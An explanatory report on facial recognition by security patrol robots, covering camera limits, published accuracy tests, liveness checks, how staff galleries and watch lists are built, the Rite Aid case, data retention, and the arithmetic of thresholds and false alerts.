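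The zoom camera can also point in only one direction at a time. At full zoom its view is about 3.3 degrees wide, so covering a full circle would take 109 views. A person walking across that view 50 m away leaves it in two seconds unless the camera turns to follow them. While it follows one person, only the fixed cameras cover everyone else, and their range is 2 m, so if ten people leave a building together, the robot may get a good picture of only one.

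### Blur, and what it costs to avoid it

Anything that moves sideways while a camera is collecting light for a frame leaves a smear. A person walking past at 1.4 m/s covers 28 mm in 1/50 of a second, almost half the distance between the eyes. At 2 m from the S5.2's fixed camera, where a face has 35 pixels between the eyes, the smear is about 16 pixels long. In 1/500 of a second the person moves 2.8 mm, and the smear is less than 2 pixels long.

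The shorter exposure lets in a tenth of the light. This hardly matters on a sunny afternoon, but in a car park at night the camera has to amplify a weak signal along with its noise, so the face comes out grainy instead of blurred. Brighter lamps solve this, but employees won't like having a robot shine a light in their faces. Infrared light is an alternative, but it works only with a camera that is sensitive to it.

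The robot's own movement also blurs the picture. The S5.2 patrols at 4 to 6 km/h (1.1 to 1.7 m/s), so when it drives past a standing guard, the picture blurs about as much as when a guard walks past a parked robot. If they pass each other in opposite directions, their speeds add up. Someone walking straight towards the lens causes little blur and usually faces it.

With the zoom camera, the bigger problem is rotation. If a bump makes the camera turn at one degree per second, its view slides sideways at 3.5 cm per second at a distance of 2 m, but at 87 cm per second at 50 m. A wobble too small to notice in the wide picture can therefore ruin the close-up. A robot can avoid most of this by stopping before it zooms in, but this slows the patrol.

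### What researchers have measured

Independent figures for patrol robots are missing from this evidence, so the nearest comparisons are fixed cameras, drones and cameras worn by police officers.

Software that recognizes faces in video has improved greatly. *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports results for 31 algorithms from 11 developers. NIST ran them on the same recordings it used in 2015, most of which show actors walking through places such as an airport concourse and a sports arena. The table gives the best algorithm's miss rate (FNIR) when the threshold is set to allow the stated number of false positives.

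| Scene | People in gallery | False positives | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television news | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

Hom and colleagues attribute the poor result for television news to the many turned heads and to gallery pictures that were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. A patrol robot with good staff photographs avoids the gallery problem but still encounters turned heads. The table also shows the best algorithm for each scene, and according to the slides, the choice of algorithm makes a big difference. NIST allowed up to 1.5 seconds of computing on one processor core for each person in each frame. That would be far too slow for a robot that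 has to raise an alert while the person is still there, unless it processed only a few frames.

NIST also tested a long-lens camera on cooperative subjects. Matching them against 48,000 people was possible at 300 m, even through heat shimmer, but became much worse from 650 m. A distance of 50 m therefore doesn't by itself prevent recognition if the lens is long enough and the subject cooperates.

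*GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) shows how much face recognition at a distance depends on the lens. The researchers filmed 70 volunteers outdoors from 100 m and compared the pictures with phone videos the volunteers had taken of themselves. When the camera used optical zoom and the volunteers stopped to face it for five to ten seconds, their eyes were about 55 pixels apart in the picture. In these conditions, four face recognition models missed 0.4% to 2.5% of true matches, depending on the model, the threshold and the number of stored pictures.

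Without zoom, the eyes were about 4 pixels apart. From a camera at ground level, combining 40 frames and storing ten pictures of each person raised the share of correct matches to about 80%. Komaty and colleagues had set the threshold on different pictures, where it gave a false match rate of 1%. The rate may differ for faces this small, and even 1% per comparison would be far too high for a search through hundreds of templates.

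From a third-floor camera without zoom, the software almost failed completely. At the threshold where misses and false matches were equally common, both rates were between 37% and 44%, when guessing would give 50%. The main cause seems to be the lack of pixels rather than the camera's height, because at 100 m a camera 9 or 10 m up looks down by only about 5 degrees, and the zoom pictures that worked so well also came from the third floor. The S5.2's fixed cameras would give 4 pixels between the eyes at about 17 m.

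The toughest tests come from BRIAR, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that covers distances up to 1,000 m and drones up to 400 m high. Liu and colleagues built FarSight for the programme, a system that combines face recognition with body shape and the way a person walks. At an FPIR of 1%, face recognition alone missed 57% of listed people in the difficult videos where a face was visible. Adding body shape and walking style reduced this to 45%. In a separate test, software that corrected for shimmering air lowered the miss rate only slightly, from 52.4% to 49.9%.

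NIST tested FarSight on BRIAR videos with a single frontal photograph of each person in the gallery. It missed 32%, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The galleries held about 560 people on average, roughly the size of a large site's staff. Most patrol robots work at much shorter distances, where shimmering air isn't an issue, but the faces in BRIAR have 15 to 100 pixels between the eyes, as would faces at the ranges SMP claims. FarSight also processes only seven frames a second on a powerful workstation graphics card, which would draw heavily on a robot's battery.

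Drones also have moving cameras, and they often see people from steeply above. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, notes that even humans find it hard to identify people in aerial footage, so a human check may not make up for a poor picture. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) matched people between drone and ground cameras by their whole bodies instead of their faces. The right person was the top match in 36% of searches with the drone at 10 m and 16% at 15 m.

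*SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) reports a much better 94.6% accuracy for a drone that matches faces on board, with 2.8% false positives and about 120 milliseconds per face. The test used 1,000 images of 20 people. It shows that a drone's onboard computer can match faces fast enough, but not how often it would be wrong with a gallery of hundreds of people.

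A police body camera is perhaps the closest comparison to a patrol robot's camera, because it moves at walking pace, sits at about the height of an S5.2, and films whoever is in front of it. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face matching on body cameras from Axon, the leading American supplier. About 50 officers took part, and the watch lists held 7,065 people, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. The police ran the trial only in daylight, and acting superintendent Kurt Martin named lighting and winter cold among the factors they would examine. Officers could switch to a higher-resolution recording mode when responding to a call. They received no alerts on the street, because trained staff reviewed the possible matches later.

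Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* adds that a "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week and that the police asked for three more weeks. The chair of Edmonton's police commission expected a report before any further action. Neither article gives an error rate, so the Edmonton trial shows what worried the police but not yet how well the cameras worked. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle affect all facial recognition systems and can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

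### Photographs and masks

People may try to fool a robot that checks staff by showing it someone else's face. A good photograph of an employee can work because it contains much the same pattern as the employee's face, and a network trained to ignore differences in lighting and camera may also ignore signs that the face is printed. A realistic mask can work for the same reason.

A liveness test checks whether the camera is seeing a real, uncovered face. Singh gave a humanoid robot two such tests. In one, the robot asked the person to make particular eye and mouth movements, which a printed photograph can't do. In the other, it used two cameras to measure depth, since a photograph is flat and a face isn't. A rigid mask has depth, so it could pass the depth test but fail the movement test. The movement test also requires stopping everyone, so a badge reader may be quicker.

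Passive tests check ordinary video for signs of paper, cloth or silicone, without requiring the person to do anything. Developers have mostly tested them at less than 1.5 m. Igene and colleagues extended the range to 100 m, using printed photographs and cloth, rigid and silicone masks. Their software classed each face as live, fake, or live but partly covered by items such as hats, scarves, glasses or wigs. The best model recognised 99.8% of the fakes, 99.0% of the covered faces and 96.5% of the uncovered live faces. If the 96.5% rate applied per person, a robot that scanned 200 bare-faced employees in a night would wrongly class about seven of them as covered or fake.

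Results were worse with a phone camera than with a long lens. At 75 m, where the phone had about 8 pixels between the eyes, the weakest model's accuracy dropped to 65%, though the best still reached 94%. So few pixels show little of a mask's texture, and the high score may be partly due to the surroundings, because the researchers chose to keep a margin around each face. On collections of attacks not used in training, accuracy was between 89% and 94%.

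Software that can tell a scarf from a mask of somebody's face is useful, because the robot can then ask the person to lower the scarf and try again. A robot that treated every scarf as a disguise would report many night-shift staff in cold weather. Checking that a face is real matters less for a watch list, because a banned shoplifter only has to hide their own face and gains nothing by impersonating an employee.

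## Building the staff gallery and the watch list

The robot compares the faces it photographs with pictures that somebody has supplied in advance, usually with a name and a reason for storing each one. Engineers call supplying these pictures enrolment. A site needs separate enrolment procedures for its staff gallery and its watch list, because employees can pose for a photograph but people such as banned shoplifters generally won't.

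### Enrolling staff

The robot makers described above publish little about how to enrol employees, so police rules for photographs are the nearest substitute. In its live facial recognition policy, British Transport Police (2026), the force that covers Britain's railways, asks for a full frontal face with a neutral expression, even lighting and a plain background. An employer can take such a photo with a phone and a blank wall. An old badge photo taken at an angle under a ceiling lamp may not be good enough.

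Each person needs at least one good picture. The railway police normally use the most recent one and consider adding others if these would improve the chance of finding the person. For a patrol robot, a sensible second picture would show the employee in their usual glasses, and a third could come from the robot's own camera on its normal route. But with three pictures for each of 500 employees, a stranger has 1,500 chances of a false match instead of 500.

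Photographs also go out of date. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022), national guidance for British forces, tells police to consider whether a face has changed or aged significantly since the picture was taken, but sets no maximum age for pictures. It also lists facial injury and surgery among the things that may affect recognition. An employer could retake photographs whenever it renews badges, and sooner for anyone whose similarity scores are falling towards the threshold.

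The railway police check that enrolment has worked by having volunteers walk past the cameras before a deployment starts. The volunteers are officers and staff on a "Blue Watchlist", which the force uses only for testing. The force then compares the number of alerts with the number of times the volunteers walked past. A new employee could walk past the robot in the same way on their first day, so that a bad photograph is found before it leads a guard to stop them.

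The safest way to handle joiners and leavers is to create a person's template when the site issues their badge and delete it when the site cancels the badge. A contractor's template can expire with the contract. Giving an afternoon visitor a paper badge and an escort is less trouble than enrolling them.

A stricter option is to load only the people on tonight's rota. If 40 of the 500 employees work nights, the robot stores 40 templates, and people who leave the company drop out automatically. But the robot will flag anyone who swaps onto the shift at the last minute as an intruder.

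Some employees will decline to join the staff gallery. A later section covers whether an employer can legally insist and whether an employee's consent means much. Unless the robot also accepts a badge or a radio tag, it will report these employees every night. It will also still scan their faces, because the software has to compute a template from a face to find out that it isn't in the gallery. They can avoid the scan only if the robot checks for a tag first and doesn't scan people who carry one, or if they can use a route it doesn't patrol. If three people out of 500 decline, the guards will soon know who they are, which puts some pressure on those three to join.

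### Who goes on a police list

A police watch list in Britain is supposed to serve one operation. The College of Policing requires forces to tie each list to a defined objective, use only pictures they hold lawfully, record where each picture came from, and load the list no more than 24 hours before the cameras go on.

Not everyone on the watch list is a suspect. The College allows forces to list people wanted by the courts, people suspected of offences, and people whose bail conditions or court orders bar them from the place. It also allows missing people at risk of harm and, in exceptional cases, victims, witnesses and associates of wanted people. For example, forces may list a bystander whom CCTV shows watching a knife attack. Even after a correct match, an officer could mistake that witness for the attacker, so the College suggests dividing the list by category.

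British Transport Police chose narrower rules for the trial they began in February 2026, leaving out missing people. Their list covers people wanted on court warrants, suspects in serious offences or crimes with a victim, and some people on bail or under court orders. Suspects in a lower category of offences are included only for domestic violence or violence against women and girls. The force wants some reason to expect the person to pass the camera, such as a nearby address or a record of offending on that part of the railway. Its head of intelligence or a deputy approves the list, and a superintendent or more senior officer normally authorises the deployment.

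The picture is nearly always a custody photograph. The force allows a CCTV still only in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life, and the commander must weigh the urgency against the extra false alerts a poor picture may cause.

According to the College, children up to the age of 13 are harder to recognise and to tell apart, so putting one on the list may produce more false alerts about others. Forces must record whether a list contains anyone under 18 or under 13.

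The list is deleted within 24 hours of the deployment, but the photographs behind it can be kept much longer. In *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See*, Gould (2026), a solicitor, points out that British police can keep custody photographs indefinitely, while the law strictly regulates how they keep DNA and fingerprints. Gould describes the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police wrongly arrested after software matched a suspect with a photograph from Choudhury's earlier arrest, which had led to no charges. The software searched stored pictures rather than a live watch list, but both draw on the same kind of photograph.

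### Who goes on a shop's list

A company can ban people without a warrant or a conviction. According to Fortune (2022), the British supermarket chain Southern Co-op listed people it had itself identified as committing crimes or behaving antisocially in its stores. Knightscope's "unwanted" list would be the same kind of list if a private client filled it.

Facewatch, a British company, runs a watch list that many shops share. According to Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, a shop that wants to add someone must upload an account of the incident with a formal witness statement, and Facewatch checks whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect that person. Police use the term "reasonable grounds" too, but here the shop making the accusation is also the victim. The notice describes no step at which the accused can respond before the listing takes effect.

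| | British Transport Police | Facewatch |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds a name | Police staff, with approval from the head of intelligence or a deputy | A shop, after review by Facewatch |
| Grounds | Warrant, suspected offence, bail condition or court order | Reasonable suspicion of an unlawful act, with a witness statement |
| Picture | Custody photograph, or CCTV in an emergency | Shop camera image |
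| How long | Until 24 hours after the deployment at most | Up to 12 months after the last incident, or two years if it involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either |
| Under-18s | Allowed, with extra safeguards | Only if their actions threaten someone's safety |

The two lists also cover different areas. The railway police search theirs at the place of the deployment. Facewatch's chief executive told Biometric Update in 2022 that stores could share a face within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in the countryside, so someone accused in one rural shop could be flagged at every subscribing store in that range. Sharing over a wider area also makes each shop's list longer, which can produce more false matches. Biometric Update reported that in one evaluation of a police system, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was ten times as high with a list of 18,000 pictures as with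 a list of 1,800.

After an investigation, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded in 2022 that Facewatch had broken several rules, including those on how long to keep data and on children's rights. It closed the case a year later without taking action because of changes that Facewatch had made or promised. Those changes are blacked out in the published letter, ICO (2023), so outsiders can't check whether they deal with the problems. Shop watch lists are also becoming more closely linked to the police. In July 2026 Biometric Update reported that Facewatch would notify police when its system matched repeat offenders.

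### Wrong entries, and how people get off

A watch list can include people who don't belong on it. If a shop lists an innocent customer and the software recognises them on their next visit, the match is correct, so none of the standard error rates includes it. Even a system with a low false positive identification rate (FPIR) can therefore flag innocent people.

People are sometimes put on watch lists wrongly. Nation.Cymru reports a complaint on behalf of Byron Long, who was put on a watch list after a B&M store accused him of stealing £75 worth of goods. In *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone”* (2025), the privacy group Big Brother Watch describes a 64-year-old woman whom Home Bargains had listed over less than £1 worth of paracetamol, which she denies taking. According to the BBC's *I was wrongly labelled a thief after face scan*, another Home Bargains store ordered Ian Clayton out,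 and Facewatch accepted that he should not have been on its system and deleted his record.

Some wrong entries may be deliberate. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) cites a former guard at a shop using Facewatch, who told the Guardian that shops had listed people for "malicious reasons". The group had heard from 21 wrongly flagged people in a year. Comparing that figure with the nearly 300,000 alerts Facewatch sent in the first half of 2026 can't give an error rate, because the 21 include only people who worked out what had happened and told a campaign group.

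Getting off a watch list takes some persistence. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support* advises people to send a data access request to both the shop and the technology company, with a copy of their ID and a photograph of their face. This means that people who object to a company holding their image have to send it another one. Each company has a month to reply, and the person can then demand a correction and complain to the ICO. Facewatch promises to delete the proof of identity after checking it, and to remove an incident if the person is found not guilty or the case is dropped. The promise to remove incidents is little help to the many people who are never prosecuted. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, from October 2026, still describes a "dizzying lack of clarity" about who is to blame when the system gets it wrong.

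A site with a robot could avoid much of this with a few rules of its own. Someone other than the guard who had the argument should approve each entry. The entry should have an expiry date, and the banned person should get a letter with the reason and the name of someone who can reverse the decision.

### Rite Aid

The fullest public account of a badly run watch list concerns fixed cameras in shops rather than robots. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to keep suspected shoplifters out. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued the company and settled with it at the same time. The FTC's complaint (2023) quotes Rite Aid's internal documents and data at length, but no court has tested the allegations. Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with them, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial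 recognition ban* (2023). In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, while the FTC says it ran in hundreds.

Rite Aid told its store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they added at least tens of thousands of people to its watch list. The list was meant for people whom Rite Aid believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores, or about whom police had issued a notice. Staff cut faces out of CCTV footage, took pictures on their phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video monitor. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures for ever. By July 2020 most entries had no name, although staff were supposed to confirm a match by calling out the person's name.

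The written picture standard was strict. It required even light, a neutral expression, no glasses and both ears equally visible. But the cameras were often blurry and adjusted badly to changes in daylight, and one employee told the supplier that most of the enrolled camera images were inadequate. One supplier had warned that an enrolment without a good photograph "is not useful". Many of the incidents happened at night, when the pictures were worst.

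A single bad entry could set off alerts all over the country. One entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another in May 2020, and by July it had caused over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Those were nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in that period, which puts the total above 20,000. The complaint doesn't explain the mechanism in detail, but a likely one is that a blurred picture contains little that is particular to one person, so its template is close to those of many other blurred faces.

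Rite Aid could have caught such entries without knowing anything about templates. Its data showed more than 2,000 alerts that came so soon after another alert for the same entry in a distant place that one person could hardly have caused both. A rule suspending any entry that triggered alerts in New York and California on the same day would have stopped the Bronx picture early. Counting "Bad Match" reports would have done so too, since staff gave that label to every alert from the picture whose outcome they recorded. But they recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of the picture's alerts, and for only about a third of alerts overall.

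Nobody had measured the system's accuracy beforehand. Rite Aid didn't ask its first supplier for test results, although the contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and it didn't count false positives during its trial in a few stores. It then changed suppliers and again didn't ask for test results. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

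Rite Aid's policy gave operators one or two hours of training, mostly on how to use the website and app and add new faces, and the company rarely checked that they had received it. The company never taught them how to compare two faces. The alerts they received generally left out the similarity score, so a guard couldn't tell a strong match from one that barely reached the threshold. For most watch-list entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. When the instruction was only to observe or offer service, staff reported asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

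Rite Aid put the cameras mainly in cities and gave priority to stores along public transport routes. About 80% of all its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Even with equal error rates for everyone, more of the false alerts would therefore have fallen on Black, Asian and Latino customers.

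Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and sent them away without their medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Employees at another store called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave, although staff described the enrolled picture as "a white lady with blonde hair". The company hadn't told customers about the system and had told employees not to reveal it, so a customer thrown out by mistake had little chance of finding out why.

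The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's announcement, the company must also delete the pictures and any algorithms it developed from them, and have its suppliers do the same. If it later uses another biometric surveillance system, it must notify the people it enrols, answer complaints in writing and delete biometric data within five years. Under the FTC's guidance for businesses, Rite Aid would also need proof of accuracy before switching on such a system and would have to shut it down if errors put customers at risk. The Federation of American Scientists blames the harm partly on poor pictures, poor training and the choice of neighbourhoods, none of which a robot with a better algorithm would fix.

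### Where the templates are kept

A robot can carry its own gallery because face templates take up very little space. A template of 512 numbers at four bytes each needs about 2 kilobytes, so templates for 500 employees fit into about 1 megabyte. Knightscope advertised 75 million police files in 2022, and storing one template for each would take about 150 gigabytes. The choice between keeping the gallery on the robot, on a server at the site or in the cloud therefore depends on factors other than storage space.

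A robot that stores the gallery on board can match faces without Wi-Fi, but anyone who steals the robot also gets the gallery. If the gallery is on a server in the building, the thief gets only what the robot had stored, plus any passwords it used to reach the server. Cloud storage makes it easy to update many sites at once, but one breach can expose all of them. Each shop that uses Facewatch photographs everyone who enters and sends the encrypted pictures to the company's cloud servers, which Amazon hosts in the UK. Facewatch also uses Amazon's software for a second check, and states in its notice that this software retains nothing.

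British Transport Police carry the watch list to the deployment on an encrypted USB drive and securely wipe the system afterwards. Users have limited permissions, and the system logs what they do. If a laptop, phone or camera goes missing, staff must report it immediately, even if its data is encrypted. A robot alone in a car park at night is an easier target than a laptop during a police operation. It would be wise to encrypt the robot's gallery and keep the key elsewhere. The robot would fetch the key at the start of each patrol and lose it if someone cut the power.

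Someone who stole a template could identify the person by using the same software to compute templates from photographs on social media and looking for the closest match. That person couldn't change their face as they would a stolen password. The details stored with the template may do more damage. Rite Aid's entries included, where known, a name, a year of birth and the alleged offence, so a leak would have exposed thousands of unproven accusations.

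The original photographs are more useful to a thief than the templates, because they work with any developer's software and an intruder could print one to fool the robot. A robot that only checks staff does not need to store them. If the robot checks a watch list, the guard needs a picture to compare with the person in front of them, but a server can send it to the guard's phone when an alert comes in.

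Suppliers need checking too. The FTC also accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 data security order, partly because the company had assessed many suppliers, including some it considered high-risk, only in conversation and had no documents to back up the assessments.

### Deleting people who match nothing

British operators of watch-list cameras promise to immediately delete the templates of people who are not on the list. The police system also blurs these people's faces, according to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*. British Transport Police delete unmatched templates immediately and data from alerts within 24 hours, with exceptions for investigations and complaints. They keep ordinary video from the same cameras for up to 31 days.

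Facewatch also deletes the template immediately if there is no match, but it keeps the picture of the face for up to seven days so that a shop can add someone after discovering a theft. In 2022 its chief executive said five days. For alerts, its privacy notice gives seven days in one place and 48 hours in another. Deleting the template but keeping the picture protects people less than it seems to, because the software can recompute the template in milliseconds. A buyer should ask how long pictures and the robot's video are kept, as well as "biometric data".

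A robot that checks staff needs nearly the opposite rule. The guard has to look at people who don't match anyone in the staff gallery, so the robot must keep their pictures until somebody has dealt with the alert. It can immediately delete the data on employees it recognises. If it instead stores each match with a time and place, the site will soon have a record of where every employee goes during the night, including how often they visit the toilets.

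## Setting the threshold and predicting the alerts

Before switching the robot on, a site can estimate how many alerts the guards will get, and how many will be wrong, from the software's false match rate (FMR), the size of its gallery and the number of people the robot will encounter.

### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. A stranger has a 0.9999 chance of not matching the first employee in the gallery, and the same chance with the second. The chance of matching none of *N* employees is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *N* times. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is what remains:

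FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When *N* × FMR is well below 1, the result is almost exactly *N* × FMR, so doubling the gallery doubles the share of strangers who match somebody. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives both forms.

The formula holds only if the comparisons are independent, every person has one picture in the gallery, and the FMR is the same for everyone. Wayman (1999), in *Error rate equations for the general biometric system*, called independence a "simplifying, but limiting" assumption. Comparisons in a search are not fully independent, because they all share one probe, and some faces and some blurred pictures resemble many others. As an extreme example, suppose one stranger in 100 has an FMR of 1 in 100 and the other 99 never match anybody. The average FMR is still 1 in 10,000. With 400 employees, the formula predicts that 3.9% of strangers will match someone,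 but the true figure is about 1%, because only one stranger in 100 can match, and nearly all of those strangers do. *N* × FMR is therefore an upper limit on the share of strangers who match, provided the FMR is right for the faces and pictures being compared.

Family resemblance also breaks the independence assumption. Grother and colleagues put one twin's photo in a gallery and searched with the other's. Identical twins very often scored above a threshold set so that only one in 1,000 searches for unlisted people would return a match. The FMR also varies with sex, age and origin, so NIST gives a version of the formula with a separate rate for each pair of groups. A later section covers these differences.

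If each of the 400 employees has three separate templates, the formula gives an FPIR of 11% instead of 3.9%. The real increase is probably smaller, since a stranger who looks nothing like one picture of an employee is unlikely to look like the other two. Some software merges a person's pictures into one template, which keeps the number of comparisons at 400.

NIST reports that a "significant minority" of search algorithms don't follow the formula. Some adjust the scores so that the FPIR stays the same as the gallery grows. A buyer of such software can't work out the FPIR from the FMR and needs a figure measured in actual searches. Grother and colleagues add that a listed person's score may then depend on who else is in the gallery, so adding names could change whether the system finds someone already in it.

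Very large galleries need an extremely low FMR. In 2022, Knightscope advertised a comparison with 75 million police files. If its software had followed the formula with an FMR of 1 in a million, the average visitor would have matched 75 wrong files. Limiting false positives to one visitor in 1,000 would have required an FMR of 1 in 75 billion. In the 2021 tests by Grother and colleagues, the two best algorithms searched 12 million police portraits. They began to miss many more people once the threshold allowed fewer than about one false positive in 400 searches, which corresponds to an FMR of roughly 1 in 5 billion. The pictures in those tests were much better than those a robot takes.

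### An office at night

This example uses assumed inputs, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. An office has 400 employees in its staff gallery, with one picture each. Its robot encounters staff 200 times per night, and the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is 3%.

At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger has a 3.9% chance of passing as an employee. At 1 in a million, the chance is 0.04%. The robot also fails to recognise staff in 3% of 200 encounters a night, so guards needlessly challenge staff six times.

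The stricter setting lets fewer intruders past but can make guards challenge more employees. Suppose the robot meets one intruder every 100 nights. At the looser setting, about one intruder in 26 gets past, or one every seven years. Suppose also that the stricter setting raises the FNIR from 3% to 5%, because more employees now score below the threshold. The guards then make ten needless challenges a night instead of six. Over seven years, that is about 10,000 extra challenges to catch one more intruder. This might be acceptable at a bank vault, but probably not at an ordinary office.

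Even at the looser setting, guards challenge about 600 employees for every intruder. After a few weeks, they may well assume that another colleague triggered the next alert.

### A stadium

Suppose a stadium has 50,000 visitors and a watch list of 500 people, five of whom turn up. Suppose also that the robots get one usable picture of each visitor, and that the software finds four of the five at an FMR of 1 in a million. An FMR that low is plausible for good pictures. *Rekognition face matching*, a document from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, reports a test of the company's software by the laboratory iBeta. On sharp, well-lit faces at a threshold of 95, the worst of six groups had about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. The rate may be much higher for a robot filming a crowd.

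The second column assumes a stricter threshold, which cuts the FMR to 1 in 10 million but finds only 70% of listed people.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FMR (assumed) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| FPIR with 500 people on the list | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| False alerts | 25 | 2.5 |
| Share of listed people found (assumed) | 80% | 70% |
| True alerts | 4 | 3.5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 58% |

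The halves are averages over many events.

At an FPIR of 0.05%, the software correctly ignores 1,999 out of every 2,000 unlisted visitors, but false alerts still outnumber true ones because the stadium holds 9,999 unlisted visitors for each listed one. With four true alerts, false alerts are in the majority unless the FPIR is below about 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500. Statisticians call the rarity of the people sought a low base rate, and it matters as much here as the quality of the software. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the police cameras at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff as a real example.

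The stricter threshold removes 90% of false alerts but misses, on average, 0.5 more listed people. That tradeoff makes sense for a list of pickpockets, but perhaps not for a list that includes someone who has threatened to kill a player.

Accuracy is a poor guide when so few visitors are on the list. With the looser threshold, the software makes 26 mistakes about 50,000 visitors (25 false alerts and one miss), so it is 99.95% accurate. A switched-off robot would miss all five listed people but raise no false alerts, so it would be 99.99% accurate. Dix (2026) makes the same point in *Facial recognition* about the 99.98% accuracy reported for Facewatch's shop system. If one visit in 10,000 involves shoplifting, software that never reported anybody would be 99.99% accurate.

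British police guidance allows more false alerts than either column. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the FPIR should be 0.1% or less in most situations, which in this stadium could mean 50 false alerts. The College also says that crowd size affects the number of false alerts more than the length of the watch list does. In the formula, doubling either one doubles the false alerts, but crowds may vary more from day to day than lists do.

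A much better ratio is possible. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested the software that two British police forces used with fixed cameras. The test was for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. At the default threshold, with 10,000 people on the list, the software found 89% of listed people and had an FPIR of about 1 in 6,000. If the FPIR shrinks in proportion to the list, the stadium, with 500 names on its list, would get 0.4 false alerts for every 4.5 true ones. But the rate is uncertain because the false positives came from only seven test subjects. No comparable test shows that a patrol robot can match it.

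### Meeting the same person all night

A patrol robot passes the same cleaner every hour, while a fixed camera at a stadium gate may see each visitor only once. If the robot has an independent 3% chance of failing to recognize the cleaner at each encounter, the chance of at least one needless challenge in ten encounters is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%.

Suppose the office's 200 encounters come from 20 night workers whom the robot meets ten times each. If the misses are independent, about five of the 20 get at least one needless challenge during the night. Now suppose the software always recognises 19 of them, who have good photographs, but misses the twentieth 60% of the time because he has grown a beard since his badge photo. The FNIR is still 3% and the guards still make six needless challenges, but they challenge the same man every time.

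Real errors resemble the second case more than the first, because their causes persist from one encounter to the next. The software compares the man with the same old photograph every time, and if he works in a badly lit corridor, the robot always films him there. False matches cluster too. Mansfield found none against a list of 178,000 pictures at a threshold of 0.64, but one test subject had false matches at 0.62, and seven did at 0.60. London's Metropolitan Police have used 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

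A site should therefore count misses per employee as well as per encounter. If one person accounts for most of the misses, a new photograph solves the problem. Lowering the threshold instead would make it easier for strangers to pass as any of the 400.

Clustering also makes repeated checks less useful against intruders. If errors were independent, a stranger with a 3.9% chance of passing one check would have almost no chance of passing ten in a row, but a stranger who closely resembles an employee may pass all ten.

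After a guard has checked the bearded man's badge, the software could store that night's picture of him and compare later probes with it. Those probes should match more easily because the beard, clothes and camera are the same, so he might be challenged once instead of six times.

If the software stores a picture after every match it makes by itself, an intruder who is once mistaken for the manager will have their own face added to the gallery under the manager's name, and will probably pass for the rest of the night. Grother and colleagues call it hazardous in access control to keep the latest accepted picture if it could have been accepted wrongly. It is safer to store only faces that a guard has checked against a badge, and to delete them when the shift ends.

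Keeping a record of earlier checks also helps in the stadium. If the robots look at every visitor four times, they run 200,000 searches, and the looser threshold could produce 100 false alerts instead of 25. Many would concern visitors whom a guard has already cleared. The software could suppress repeat alerts for the same visitor and the same watch-list entry, but should still report that visitor if they match someone else on the list. However, if a guard wrongly clears a listed person, that person can move around unchallenged until the match ends.

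### Amazon's 80%

The best-known argument about thresholds began in July 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. For this test, which cost $12.33, the ACLU loaded 25,000 arrest photographs into Rekognition, Amazon's face matching service, and searched them for every member of Congress. It left the threshold at Amazon's default, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

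Amazon replied that the default threshold of 80% was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but not for identifying people with reasonable certainty, as Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports. Amazon repeated the search at 99% with a collection 30 times as large and found no misidentifications.

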